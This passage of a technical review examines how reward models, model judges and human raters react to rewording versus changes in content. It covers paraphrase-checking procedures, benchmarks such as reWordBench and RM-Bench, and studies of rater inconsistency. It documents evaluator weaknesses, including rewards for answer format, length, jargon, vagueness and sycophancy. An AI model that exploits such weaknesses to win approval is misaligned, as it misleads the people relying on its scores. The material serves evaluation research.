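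The checker did worse on ambiguous material. On 1,350 items from ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people disagree about, its verdicts matched the majority's label 80.3% of the time. It rejected 27% of the correct labels and accepted 16% of the wrong ones. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as a worst case, but advice full of hedges and exceptions may be more like these ambiguous pairs than like clear-cut ones.

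Even a perfect score for keeping labels would not show that the edits kept the reasons. If the label for the boiler advice is "recommends replacement", it stays the same when an edit lowers the repair price to £90, turns a likely failure into a certain one, or removes the exception for a warranty. An edit that keeps every reason should also keep the label, but many edits that keep the label lose a reason. The 94% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of edits that left all the content intact than to an estimate of that share.

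The five sentence pairs that failed were borderline cases in which the generator had narrowed or softened the text, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A lenient reviewer would have passed them all. The reviewer noticed the change because the label depended on that word. The same softening elsewhere in the text could have left the label unchanged and passed review.

*Brittlebench* (2026) uses a similar standard for altered test questions. It counts an altered question as equivalent to the original if the expected answer is the same and no information needed to reach it has been removed. This works for questions with one right answer, but approval has no right answer, and almost any claim in a response can affect it.

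### What strict checks leave out

Rejecting doubtful variants makes the remaining ones more accurate, but it can change which responses the test covers. In Klein's study, both judges accepted 93% of gender swaps in biographies, 41% of food edits in restaurant reviews and only 13% of one set of edits that replaced a religious or sexual identity in online comments. Replacing the identity often changed a claim the comment made about the group. Few comments that make such claims passed the check, though they may be the ones a tester most wants to study.

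Length can have the same effect. *Can We Trust the Judges?* notes that long answers need heavier edits than short ones to change the meaning noticeably. Heavier edits give a checker more to object to. Suppose a test begins with 100 short responses and 100 long ones, and the rater's framing sensitivity is 4 points for the short ones and 16 for the long ones, for an average of 10. If the checks keep 90 short responses and 30 long ones, the average falls to 7, even though every remaining variant is sound.

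The tester can restore the original balance by giving the two groups equal weight, which brings the average back to 10. This assumes that the 30 remaining long responses resemble the 70 that were removed. If the remaining ones are the long responses with the fewest caveats, no weighting can make up for the missing responses.

Klein recalculated the results with and without the filter, and in most settings they hardly changed. The exception was the restaurant reviews, where the best probes for service sentiment also reacted to edits about food. For one language model, the food edits moved the score by 0.61 to 1.15 times the gap between good and bad service with every edit included, and by 0.46 to 0.89 times with only accepted edits. The filter may have removed faulty edits that also changed the service, or it may have removed the most extensive rewrites. These explanations lead to different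 conclusions, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

Filtering variants can also favour strong edits. Matera kept a rewritten earnings call only if the model that wrote it also judged the change to be correct and "clear and evident". The calls that passed probably have a more pronounced tone than executives normally use, so their average effect may not apply to subtler wording.

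Letting the generator try again after a rejection, as Ravuru and Srivastava do, saves more responses but also gives faulty edits more chances to pass the check. Some responses can't be edited as requested, so every attempt at them will be faulty. If a checker accepts 16% of faulty edits and judges each attempt independently, three attempts give a 41% chance that at least one gets through. This is another reason to let the generator decline, and a reason to limit the number of attempts.

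### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines the tools so that each covers some of the others' errors.

1. Before generating anything, list the reasons in each original response, including the inferences, and decide what would count as a change to them.
2. Use a program to confirm that the requested value has changed everywhere and to flag any other difference in figures, names, negations or words such as "likely".
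3. Have two models from different families compare the claims in each pair, in random order and without knowing which version is the original. Reject any unrequested change to a reason, however minor, and record why.
4. Draw a random sample of accepted variants, a smaller one of rejected variants, and some variants with planted errors. Give the mixture to two people who don't know the models' verdicts or the requested edit, and ask them to list every difference in content.
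5. Settle the rules and the error rates before any rater sees a variant.

The sample of rejected variants shows how many sound edits the checks discarded and what kind of responses those edits came from. The planted errors show how often the readers miss errors.

The sample of accepted variants provides the two error rates needed for the earlier correction for faulty variants. Suppose the readers find content changes in 12 of 200 accepted paraphrases (6%) and failures in 16 of 200 accepted reason-altering edits (8%). In the running example, the model judge changed its choice after 14% of paraphrases and 41% of reason-altering edits. The correction changes these rates to 12.1% and 43.5%. Subtracting the 8% of choices that change on a repeat from the corrected paraphrase rate gives a framing sensitivity of 4.1 points, compared with 6 before the correction.

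The tester should also account for uncertainty in the fault rate when estimating framing sensitivity. Finding 12 faults in 200 paraphrases is compatible with a true rate between about 3.5% and 10%, which puts framing sensitivity between 4.9 and 2.6 points, before allowing for chance in the ratings. If the readers caught only two-thirds of the planted errors, the true number of faulty paraphrases is probably closer to 18, and the estimate falls to 3.1 points.

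A tester who can't afford a new human sample for every test might reuse a checker's known error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

> Share of sound variants before checking = (share accepted + share of faulty ones rejected − 1) / (share of faulty ones rejected + share of sound ones accepted − 1)

The restaurant figures give (0.443 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.50 − 1), or 83%, which matches the human labels. The other 17% of pairs are faulty, and the judges accept 16% of those. These accepted faulty pairs are about 2.7% of all pairs. Since the judges accept 44.3% of all pairs, about 6% of the accepted pairs are faulty.

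The correction's weakness is that it divides by 0.34, so an error of 2 points in the share accepted becomes an error of about 6 points in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unstable when the human-labelled sample is small, and biased when it differs from the material under test. Error rates from short restaurant reviews may be badly wrong for long answers about boilers, so checking a fresh sample of the accepted variants is safer.

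## What the tests have found about reward models and model judges

Some reward models and model judges reverse their ranking of two answers when only the layout changes, and some hardly react when an answer becomes wrong. The evidence for these failures is stronger in some studies than in others, because researchers have checked their edited variants to very different standards.

### Changes to wording and layout

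By early 2025, the best reward models ranked at least 95% of the answer pairs in RewardBench correctly. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered these pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations follow fixed rules, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, or are paraphrases written by a language model. Most alter both answers in the same way, so a reward model that gives lower scores to text with stray quotation marks should lower both scores and keep its ranking.

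The clearest failure was in mathematics. Every correct solution in RewardBench gives its final answer in a box, and every wrong one gives it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case. The mathematics stayed the same, so a faulty variant is very unlikely to explain the drop. The reward model had probably learned to recognise the format as well as the right answer.

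The paraphrases are less certain because Llama-3-70B wrote them, rewording the question and both answers. These are the results for a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way.

| RewardBench category | Accuracy on the original pairs | Points lost after paraphrasing | Points lost after other alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
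| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

A loss of accuracy understates how many rankings changed, because some wrong rankings become right. If paraphrasing reverses right and wrong rankings equally often, then:

> Loss of accuracy = share of rankings reversed × (2 × original accuracy − 1)

By this formula, paraphrasing reversed about 6% of the rankings for ordinary chat and 16% for difficult chat, although accuracy fell by a similar amount in both.

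Faulty paraphrases could account for some of these reversals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases may not preserve meaning perfectly, and one of their examples drops a claim. The original answer says that sharks, whales and dolphins are *common* ocean animals, while the paraphrase says only that the ocean is home to them. The study also tests only changes in wording, not changes in reasons.

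Two model judges were steadier on a different task. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) showed them logs of an AI agent playing a text-based game and asked which of the 30 steps contained a mistake. The task raises the same question of whether a judge follows the content or the wording, although it does not test approval. A simple classifier that read one step at a time picked the faulty step in all 311 logs, so the wording alone was enough to find the mistake.

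Xu and Gao tested whether the judges relied on that wording by having DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrase the agent's reasoning at the faulty step. As a control, they also had it paraphrase the step before. They used the 285 logs in which the mistake came after the first step.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original logs | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy after rewording the faulty step | 62.5% | 58.9% |
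| Change in points, with 95% interval | +1.4 (−2.2 to +4.9) | +0.4 (−2.7 to +3.5) |
| Answers that changed after rewording the faulty step | 44 of 285 | 46 of 285 |
| Answers that changed after rewording the step before | 37 of 285 | 46 of 285 |

The intervals make a loss of more than about 2 points unlikely for GPT-4.1, and more than about 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. A loss as large as the 5 points in ordinary chat on reWordBench falls outside both intervals, but a loss of 1 point is still possible. Narrowing GPT-4.1's interval to plus or minus 1 point would take roughly 3,500 logs.

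The intervals also apply only to accuracy, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-4.1 gave a different answer for 44 logs, or 15% of them. Twelve answers went from right to wrong, 16 from wrong to right, and 16 from one wrong step to another. Xu and Gao report no repeat runs on identical logs, so it is unclear how many of these answers would have changed without any rewording. In the control, rewording the step before the faulty one changed almost as many answers. This suggests that the wording of the faulty step had little special influence, but GPT-4.1 could still be sensitive to rewording in general.

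Faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain this null result, because they would usually cause extra changes. Xu and Gao also read 60 of the pairs and found 56 equivalent and four slightly different. A bigger concern is that the paraphrases changed too little of the wording. Without retraining, the classifier still found the faulty step in 273 of the 285 reworded logs. Most of the revealing wording had survived, so a judge could still have used it.

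Another result from the same study shows that a judge can pass a paraphrase test while relying on a clue that paraphrasing leaves intact. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on the correct answers, which raised their accuracy on new logs to almost 100%. Rewording the faulty step made no measurable difference to these judges either. But the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the faulty step, which gave the judges another clue. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, compared with 4 for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5.

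### Errors in the content

A reward model's score may barely change when an answer becomes wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. One reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

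RM-Bench tests both reasons and wording. For each question, Liu and colleagues use a correct and an incorrect answer, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They compare every correct version with every incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons per question. The styles match in three comparisons, the correct answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted in three, and the incorrect answer is in the other three.

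| Reward model | Correct answer more detailed or formatted | Same style | Incorrect answer more detailed or formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| NCSOFT's correction of FsfairX | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork reward model had the best overall average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, it was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. NCSOFT tried to remove biases from FsfairX, and the resulting model scored 7 points higher in those comparisons but 2 points lower when the correct answer had the more elaborate style. SOLAR prefers plainer answers and does best when the correct answer is the plainer one.

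The same-style column is the better evidence of why raters approve of a response, although the quality of the pairs varies by subject. For general questions, GPT-4o introduced factual errors into its own correct answers, and people confirmed the errors. The mathematics and programming pairs are separate attempts at the same problem, so they may differ in many ways besides the error. In the safety pairs, the harmful answers came from a different language model than the safe ones.

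The last column is harder to interpret because the styles also differ in content. For general questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones more than 400. A long answer with one error may contain plenty of useful information that the short answer lacks, so preferring it is not purely about style. GPT-4o may also have removed content along with the formatting. The correct answers to safety questions average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without it, and markup alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

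The scores date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to current reward models. But they may have reflected how well the reward models worked in training. Liu and colleagues compared language models that developers had trained with four different reward models. The language models tended to do better in mathematics, programming and safety when their reward models did better on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.55. With so few models, this could be chance (p = 0.07).

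### Reviewers that miss broken arguments

Edits can damage a response's reasoning as well as its facts. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, edited whole papers on artificial intelligence and language processing so that the evidence no longer supported the conclusions. They also made neutral edits, so their study tests how reviewers respond to both reasoning and wording. Twelve automatic reviewers, all based on language models, wrote a report on each version.

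GPT-4o-mini first lists a paper's findings, the conclusions that support each finding and the results that support each conclusion. Human annotators judged 77% of a sample of these extracted statements accurate, and Dycke and Gurevych revised the instructions afterward. The generator then breaks one of the links that support the most important finding.

| What the generator changes | How | Example |
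|---|---|---|
| A finding | It turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or removes a condition | A method that beat certain earlier methods now beats all existing ones |
| A conclusion | It adds a claim that the experiments don't support | A 5% improvement gains a mention of an even greater 7% improvement |
| A result | It reverses or weakens the evidence | A score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

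GPT-4o-mini then applies the change throughout the text, tables and captions. If a model judge rejects the edited paper, the generator tries the next most important finding. This produced 391 flawed versions of 133 papers.

For the neutral edits, a smaller model called Phi-4 switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British or introduced minor language mistakes. A fourth kind of edit altered the spacing and moved tables and captions to the end. The 540 neutral versions changed slightly more text on average than the flawed ones, so they provide the size-matched baseline that Yang and colleagues recommend.

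Dycke and Gurevych compared each report with the reviewer's report on the original paper. They counted comments about the research logic, calculated the share of positive statements and recorded the overall score. A flawed paper should receive more comments about its logic, less praise and a lower score than a neutral version. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 12 reviewers showed a statistically significant difference on any measure. Before correction, two of the 36 comparisons fell below the usual 5% threshold, about what chance would produce.

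Faulty edits can't easily explain this. Three postgraduate researchers examined 92 flawed versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness and 79.4% were minimal. If a tenth of the edits failed, the average reaction would shrink by only about a tenth. The edits that were not minimal also changed other things, which would normally give a reviewer more to react to.

The 90.2% is less reliable than it looks, however. The annotators' agreement on whether an edit damaged soundness was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some edits merely inserted the word "significant", which may not be a claim about statistics. The annotators also saw the edits highlighted, whereas the reviewers had to find them in a full paper. No human reviewers read the flawed versions without highlighting, so the study doesn't show how many of the flaws a careful person would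 catch.

The result also does not rule out small reactions. Averaged over the three measures, the largest difference between flawed and neutral versions was 0.126 times the standard deviation for neutral edits. If the versions were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.07 standard deviations. The test would probably have detected a true difference of 0.25 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed one of 0.1.

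Dycke and Gurevych checked that their measures could detect a reaction by building an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score. Its average difference was 1.7 standard deviations. This reaction was easy to detect because the artificial reviewer's reports on neutral versions were paraphrases of one original report and so varied little. The real reviewers' reports varied much more, which would have made the same reaction harder to detect.

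That variation may be a fault. After neutral edits, the claims in a reviewer's two reports overlapped by only 27% to 57% on average, depending on the reviewer. Errors in matching the claims probably explain little of this, since the artificial reviewer's overlap was 96%. But Dycke and Gurevych report no repeated reviews of identical papers, so the figures don't separate sensitivity to wording from ordinary inconsistency. They ran the tests in 2025 with models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and stronger models may do better.

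### Where models and people disagree

The studies above compare models' judgments with an answer that researchers had already decided was right. Many features have no such answer, so it is better to ask whether models prefer a feature more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares the preferences of reward models, model judges and people on the same pairs of responses. It tests five features, some more closely tied to wording than others.

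| Feature | What GPT-4o had to do | Wording or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make the response longer and change nothing else | Both, because extra words often bring extra claims |
| Structure | Make the response more structured | Mostly wording |
| Jargon | Use specialist terms | Mostly wording, although technical terms can add claims |
| Sycophancy | Agree more with the user | Both, because agreement can change the answer |
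| Vagueness | Mention more aspects but explain none in detail | Mostly reasons, because specific content disappears |

GPT-4o produced the pairs by rewriting each answer twice, first to strengthen the feature and then to remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature, mostly real ones from users and researchers. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques.

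Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. The reward models were four open models trained on the Skywork preference data. Their average results were:

| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
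| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

People liked structured answers just as much as the reward models did, so the high figure for structure is not a sign of bias by this standard. The reward models were biased toward jargon, because they chose it more than twice as often as people did, even though they chose it less than half the time. The three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

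Comparing models with people on the same pairs partly protects the result from faulty variants. If GPT-4o dropped a useful caveat while adding jargon, both the reward model and the people judged the version without the caveat. The omission could change how often each preferred that version, but it would explain the gap between them only if it affected their choices differently. That could happen if people overlooked a missing detail that lowered the model's score, or the reverse.

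The vagueness result is probably the most worrying, because the vague versions contain weaker reasons. In one example, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it "helps with weight" and "supports health". Preferring the vague answer suggests failing to value specific content, not just favoring a certain style. However, three of the researchers judged these pairs because the questions needed expert knowledge, and they knew what the study was testing.

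Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a reward model and the human majority disagreed about individual pairs. They disagreed on an average of 39.4% of pairs across all five features, and on more than 50% for jargon. A reward model that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people about 49% of the time. So the reward models' choices barely predicted which answers people thought jargon improved or spoiled.

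Human choices on individual pairs were not very consistent either. The published agreement figures imply that all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a majority, and on 19 of 85 for sycophancy. If each person had tossed a coin, about a quarter of the votes would have been unanimous. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable than the disagreement on particular pairs. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, where 56 of 98 votes were unanimous.

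In the published instructions, the prompt that should remove structure is a copy of the one that removes flattery. This is probably a printing error, because two versions with equally clear structure would be unlikely to produce an 89.5% preference. But readers can't check how GPT-4o was told to make the less structured versions.

Some of the bias may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Mild tendencies like these may be enough for a reward model to learn a stronger preference, although the responses also differed in other ways.

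### What retraining changes

Training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores can make it less sensitive to harmless rewording. When Wu and colleagues did this, the points lost to reWordBench's alterations fell from 15.3 to 7.9 for ordinary chat and from 16.6 to 8.7 for difficult chat. The training helped even with alterations the model had not seen before.

The gains came with lower accuracy on safety questions. The new reward model scored 78.9% on the original questions, compared with 84.6% for the standard model, and 73.1% on the altered ones, compared with 75.3%. Its accuracy dropped less between the two sets, by 5.8 points rather than 9.3.

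Training on paraphrases also did little to reduce the accuracy lost on paraphrases in two of the four categories. The loss fell from 6.6 to 6.4 points for difficult chat and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 for reasoning, possibly because some paraphrases changed which answer was better. A reward model that judged those answers correctly would still appear to lose accuracy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove specific preferences instead. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing response. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original winner to this new version. They used only 750 to 1,000 such pairs for most features and 500 for sycophancy.

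| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it, in points | Change in disagreement with people, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance would explain. For structure, the reward models already matched people's preferences, so making them choose structured responses less often could only increase disagreement.

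The training pairs help explain this overcorrection. GPT-4o added the feature only to losing responses, so the new pairs included no examples of a list or a technical term improving an answer. The reward model could learn from them that lists are bad, but not when they are useful. The results for length fit this explanation, since the retrained models chose the longer version much less often but were hardly better at predicting which longer answers people would prefer.

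GPT-4o also wrote the test pairs, using the same instructions for adding each feature as in the training pairs. It wrote both versions in every test pair, so a general penalty on its style would not explain the gains. But the reward models may have learned to recognise how GPT-4o adds jargon. Testing them on jargon added by another model or by people would show how far the improvement extends.

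## What the tests have found about human raters

A reward model scores each version of a response independently. A person may remember the first version, notice the edit, guess what the test is about or get tired, so tests with people need more careful design.

### What changes when the rater is a person

Someone who recognises a text may repeat their earlier score, which makes them look steadier than they are. Memory can also make people look more sensitive to wording, because identical text is easier to recognise than a paraphrase. Suppose a person's scores change by 8 points out of 100 on average when they judge a text afresh, and wording doesn't affect their scores. If they recognise half of the repeated texts and a quarter of the paraphrases, and repeat their old scores for those, the average change is 4 points for repeats and 6 for paraphrases. The 2-point difference would be wrongly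 measured as framing sensitivity.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a text and its repeat, and using separate sessions where possible. Their most thorough design leaves one to two weeks between ratings. A long gap weakens memory, but it also gives people time to change their minds. Repeats and variants should have the same gap so that any such changes affect both equally.

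Raters noticing the edit is a problem mainly when they see the versions close together. Someone who reads the £900 and £90 versions of the boiler advice side by side will realise that the test is about the price. Their answer shows that they can take the price into account when the comparison draws attention to it, but they might have skimmed past it in a single response.

If everyone rates the originals first and the variants later, fatigue may change the scores regardless of the edit. Giving each person a different random order largely solves this. The problem could be harder to remove in ordinary training data, where nobody controls the conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. For example, if people choose the more comforting of two replies 50% of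 the time when rested and 60% when strained, and a third of the ratings come from strained people, the overall figure will be about 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't bring it back to 50%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this effect as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but they don't show that it happens.

Asking raters about specific errors can change their overall scores. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group check responses for a list of errors before giving an overall score, while another group gave only the overall score. The overall scores followed the listed errors more closely in the first group. Asking raters in advance which reasons matter to them may similarly make them pay more attention to those reasons. To reduce this effect, a tester could ask well before the rating session or ask a separate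 group of similar people.

Cost may not be a major obstacle. Hosking and colleagues paid 30p for each pair of responses that a person scored for overall quality. At that price, 10 people could rate 200 responses in four versions (the original, a repeat, a paraphrase and a reason-altering edit) for £1,200, before any platform fees. Writing and checking the variants may cost more. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 1,000 pairs of equivalent wordings might take two to four hours of skilled work, but that allows only 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which is hardly enough time to read both wordings.

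### One person or different people

The tester has to decide whether the same person sees both versions.

| Design | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One person sees both versions side by side | Which version the person prefers | The comparison reveals the edit |
| One person rates both versions days apart | How much that person's score changes, in either direction | Memory, changes of mind and people who don't come back |
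| Different people rate each version | The average shift in score | Changes in opposite directions cancel out |

If different people rate each version, no rater can remember the other one, but this requires many more raters because some people score more generously than others. Suppose raters' usual scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each score has a further random error with a standard deviation of 10. To measure the effect of one edit to one response with a standard error of 2 points, a tester would need about 325 people if each rated one version, but only 50 if each rated both.

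The tester can recover much of this precision by giving each rater many responses but only one version of each. Each rater then sees some originals and some variants, so generous and harsh raters affect both groups about equally.

However, this arrangement can't measure framing sensitivity, because that depends on the size of each person's change in rating, and nobody rates both the original and the paraphrase. Reason sensitivity is easier to measure with different people because its formula uses signed changes, which can be calculated from the group averages.

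### The same response, scored twice

The clearest evidence of human inconsistency comes from PRISM, a collection of scores that people gave to chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

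These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader figures don't provide a rate either. In one table, 20% of closely matched pairs differ by 15 points or more, while another table gives 55% at the same similarity threshold. Both figures probably include different responses to the same prompt, which people may have good reason to score differently. When they narrowed down the inconsistent pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues found 135 with identical prompts, only 65 of which also had identical responses.

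Even the 44 strictest matches may not be perfect repeats, because the matching did not require the earlier conversations to be the same. The same polite closing message may deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad advice.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, in which the person gave a score without having a real opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, four to misreading or confusion, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. The researchers based the classification partly on whether the content gave anyone a plausible reason for a preference, so this result is not independent evidence about those exchanges. It is still a good reason to choose responses that people are likely to have a view about, because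 ratings of a paraphrased "Hi there!" would mostly be noise.

### Prompts judged to be equivalent

To study wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They searched the existing prompts for pairs with similar embeddings, rather than generating paraphrases, and found seven pairs that the same people had rated. One researcher then judged three pairs equivalent and the other four different in a way that should affect the rating.

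| Topic | Main difference between the prompts | Average ratings | Judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a nuclear reactor | Technical wording and stated aim | 79.6 and 64.7 | Yes |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | A general question or a request for detailed steps | 48.2 and 49.3 | Yes |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Senior executives in general or the chief executive | 6.2 and 6.2 | Yes |
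| School records | Grades only or wider personal details | 28.4 and 51.1 | No |
| Cruelty to a cat | Less or more graphic | 68.2 and 74.2 | No |
| Objects used for self-injury | With or without a stated wish to avoid the risks | 63.1 and 68.4 | No |
| Gaining young people's trust online | Under 12 or aged 14 to 16 | 85.9 and 79.5 | No |

Across the three prompt pairs judged equivalent, 47 of 281 pairs of ratings (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, more than for three of the four pairs that were supposed to differ. Either wording has a large effect on these raters or the reactor prompts aren't equivalent.

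There is a good case that the two prompts aren't equivalent. The first asks how to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second asks how to maximise power by changing boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The second could be more dangerous, because ignoring an alarm leaves the shutdown system working. But a rapid rise in reactivity sounds like an accident, while maximum power sounds like a production target, so a rater could reasonably find the first request worse, and it did have the higher average rating.

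One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The zero is hard to justify on any reading, but it could be a slip, a misunderstanding or a reaction to the wording. Nobody in this analysis rated an identical prompt twice, so there is no way to tell which.

The other two pairs aren't true paraphrases either. Asking what degrees senior executives usually hold is different from asking where the chief executive studied, and the two questions are equivalent only in being harmless. With average ratings of about 6, people also had little room to disagree, and only 5% of their ratings differed by more than 30 points. For the app prompts, the figure was 22%, although the averages were almost equal. Either ordinary inconsistency or people reacting to the wording in opposite directions would produce that pattern.

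The 16.7% therefore does not measure framing sensitivity. It has no repeat baseline to subtract, it mixes the effects of wording and content, and it concerns the harmfulness of prompts rather than approval of responses.

The four pairs judged different are closer to reason-altering edits. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 27% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction and 8% by more than 15 points in the opposite direction. All four averages moved as predicted, so the raters as a group noticed the changes, but the other 65% of the ratings differed by 15 points or less.

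A supplementary survey gave 15 people two pairs of prompts with different wording. The average ratings differed by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for one of them. Only about 13% of participants, or two people, reportedly changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. The published spread implies an average shift of about 26 points for one pair. To produce that shift, those two people would have had to move almost the full length of the scale, and everyone else just under 15 points in the same direction. The survey also included chatbot responses, but the published example changes only the question, from how much people "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it.

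Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a topic, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. This measure can penalise good judgement, because someone who rates mild privacy cases 20 and serious ones 90 may look inconsistent, while someone who rates them all 60 will look consistent. A paraphrase test used alone has the same weakness.

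### Generated framings of true and false claims

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested people on reframed versions of short factual claims instead of AI responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote each claim in five ways: with an appeal to authority, consensus or prestige, or in emotional or sensational language. Another small model checked whether each version still made the same assertion and rejected 8% of them.

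For the human study, De Lima and colleagues chose 20 true and 20 false claims and used all six versions of each, including the original. They recruited 120 people and asked each to judge the accuracy of 20 claims without looking anything up. Nobody saw two versions of the same claim, so memory of an earlier version could not affect their judgement. Ten people judged each version, for a total of 2,400 judgements.

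People accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. Acceptance varied with the framing to a statistically significant degree for false claims (p = 0.038) but not for true claims (p = 0.23). De Lima and colleagues conclude that framing mainly affects the acceptance of false claims.

That conclusion requires a test of the difference between the two effects (an *interaction* test), which the main results don't include. One effect can be significant and another not, even when they are nearly the same size. The test statistic was 11.80 for false claims and 6.88 for true ones, and the threshold for significance with six versions is 11.07. The two effects are 0.10 and 0.08 in *Cramér's V*, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1.

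The published totals limit the size of the interaction but are not enough to calculate it exactly. The interaction statistic could be below 1 if the same framings raised acceptance of both true and false claims, or about 18 if the framings that raised acceptance of false claims lowered it for true ones. If the two patterns were unrelated, it would be between 9 and 10, which is not significant. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no difference to a clear one.

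The results for topics that people said they knew well have a similar problem. People accepted false claims significantly more than half the time in the emotional and prestige versions, but they also did so in the original wording, at 66%. Comparing each framing with 50% therefore does not show that it worked better than the original wording.

Faulty paraphrases could also explain why framing seemed to matter more for false claims. One published example begins with the true claim that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The emotional version gives his birthplace only as Texas. The same edit to a false claim that he was born in Houston, Texas, would make it true. Dropping a detail can make a false claim true but not a true claim false, so this fault would raise acceptance of false claims in particular.

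Other framings add apparent evidence. For example, "According to a widely recognized authority" gives the reader a reason to believe the claim, even though the generator invented the authority.

### Confident answers and planted errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether confidence had a similar effect in longer AI responses. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The results exclude refusals.

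| Instruction to the model | Responses in which crowd workers found a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
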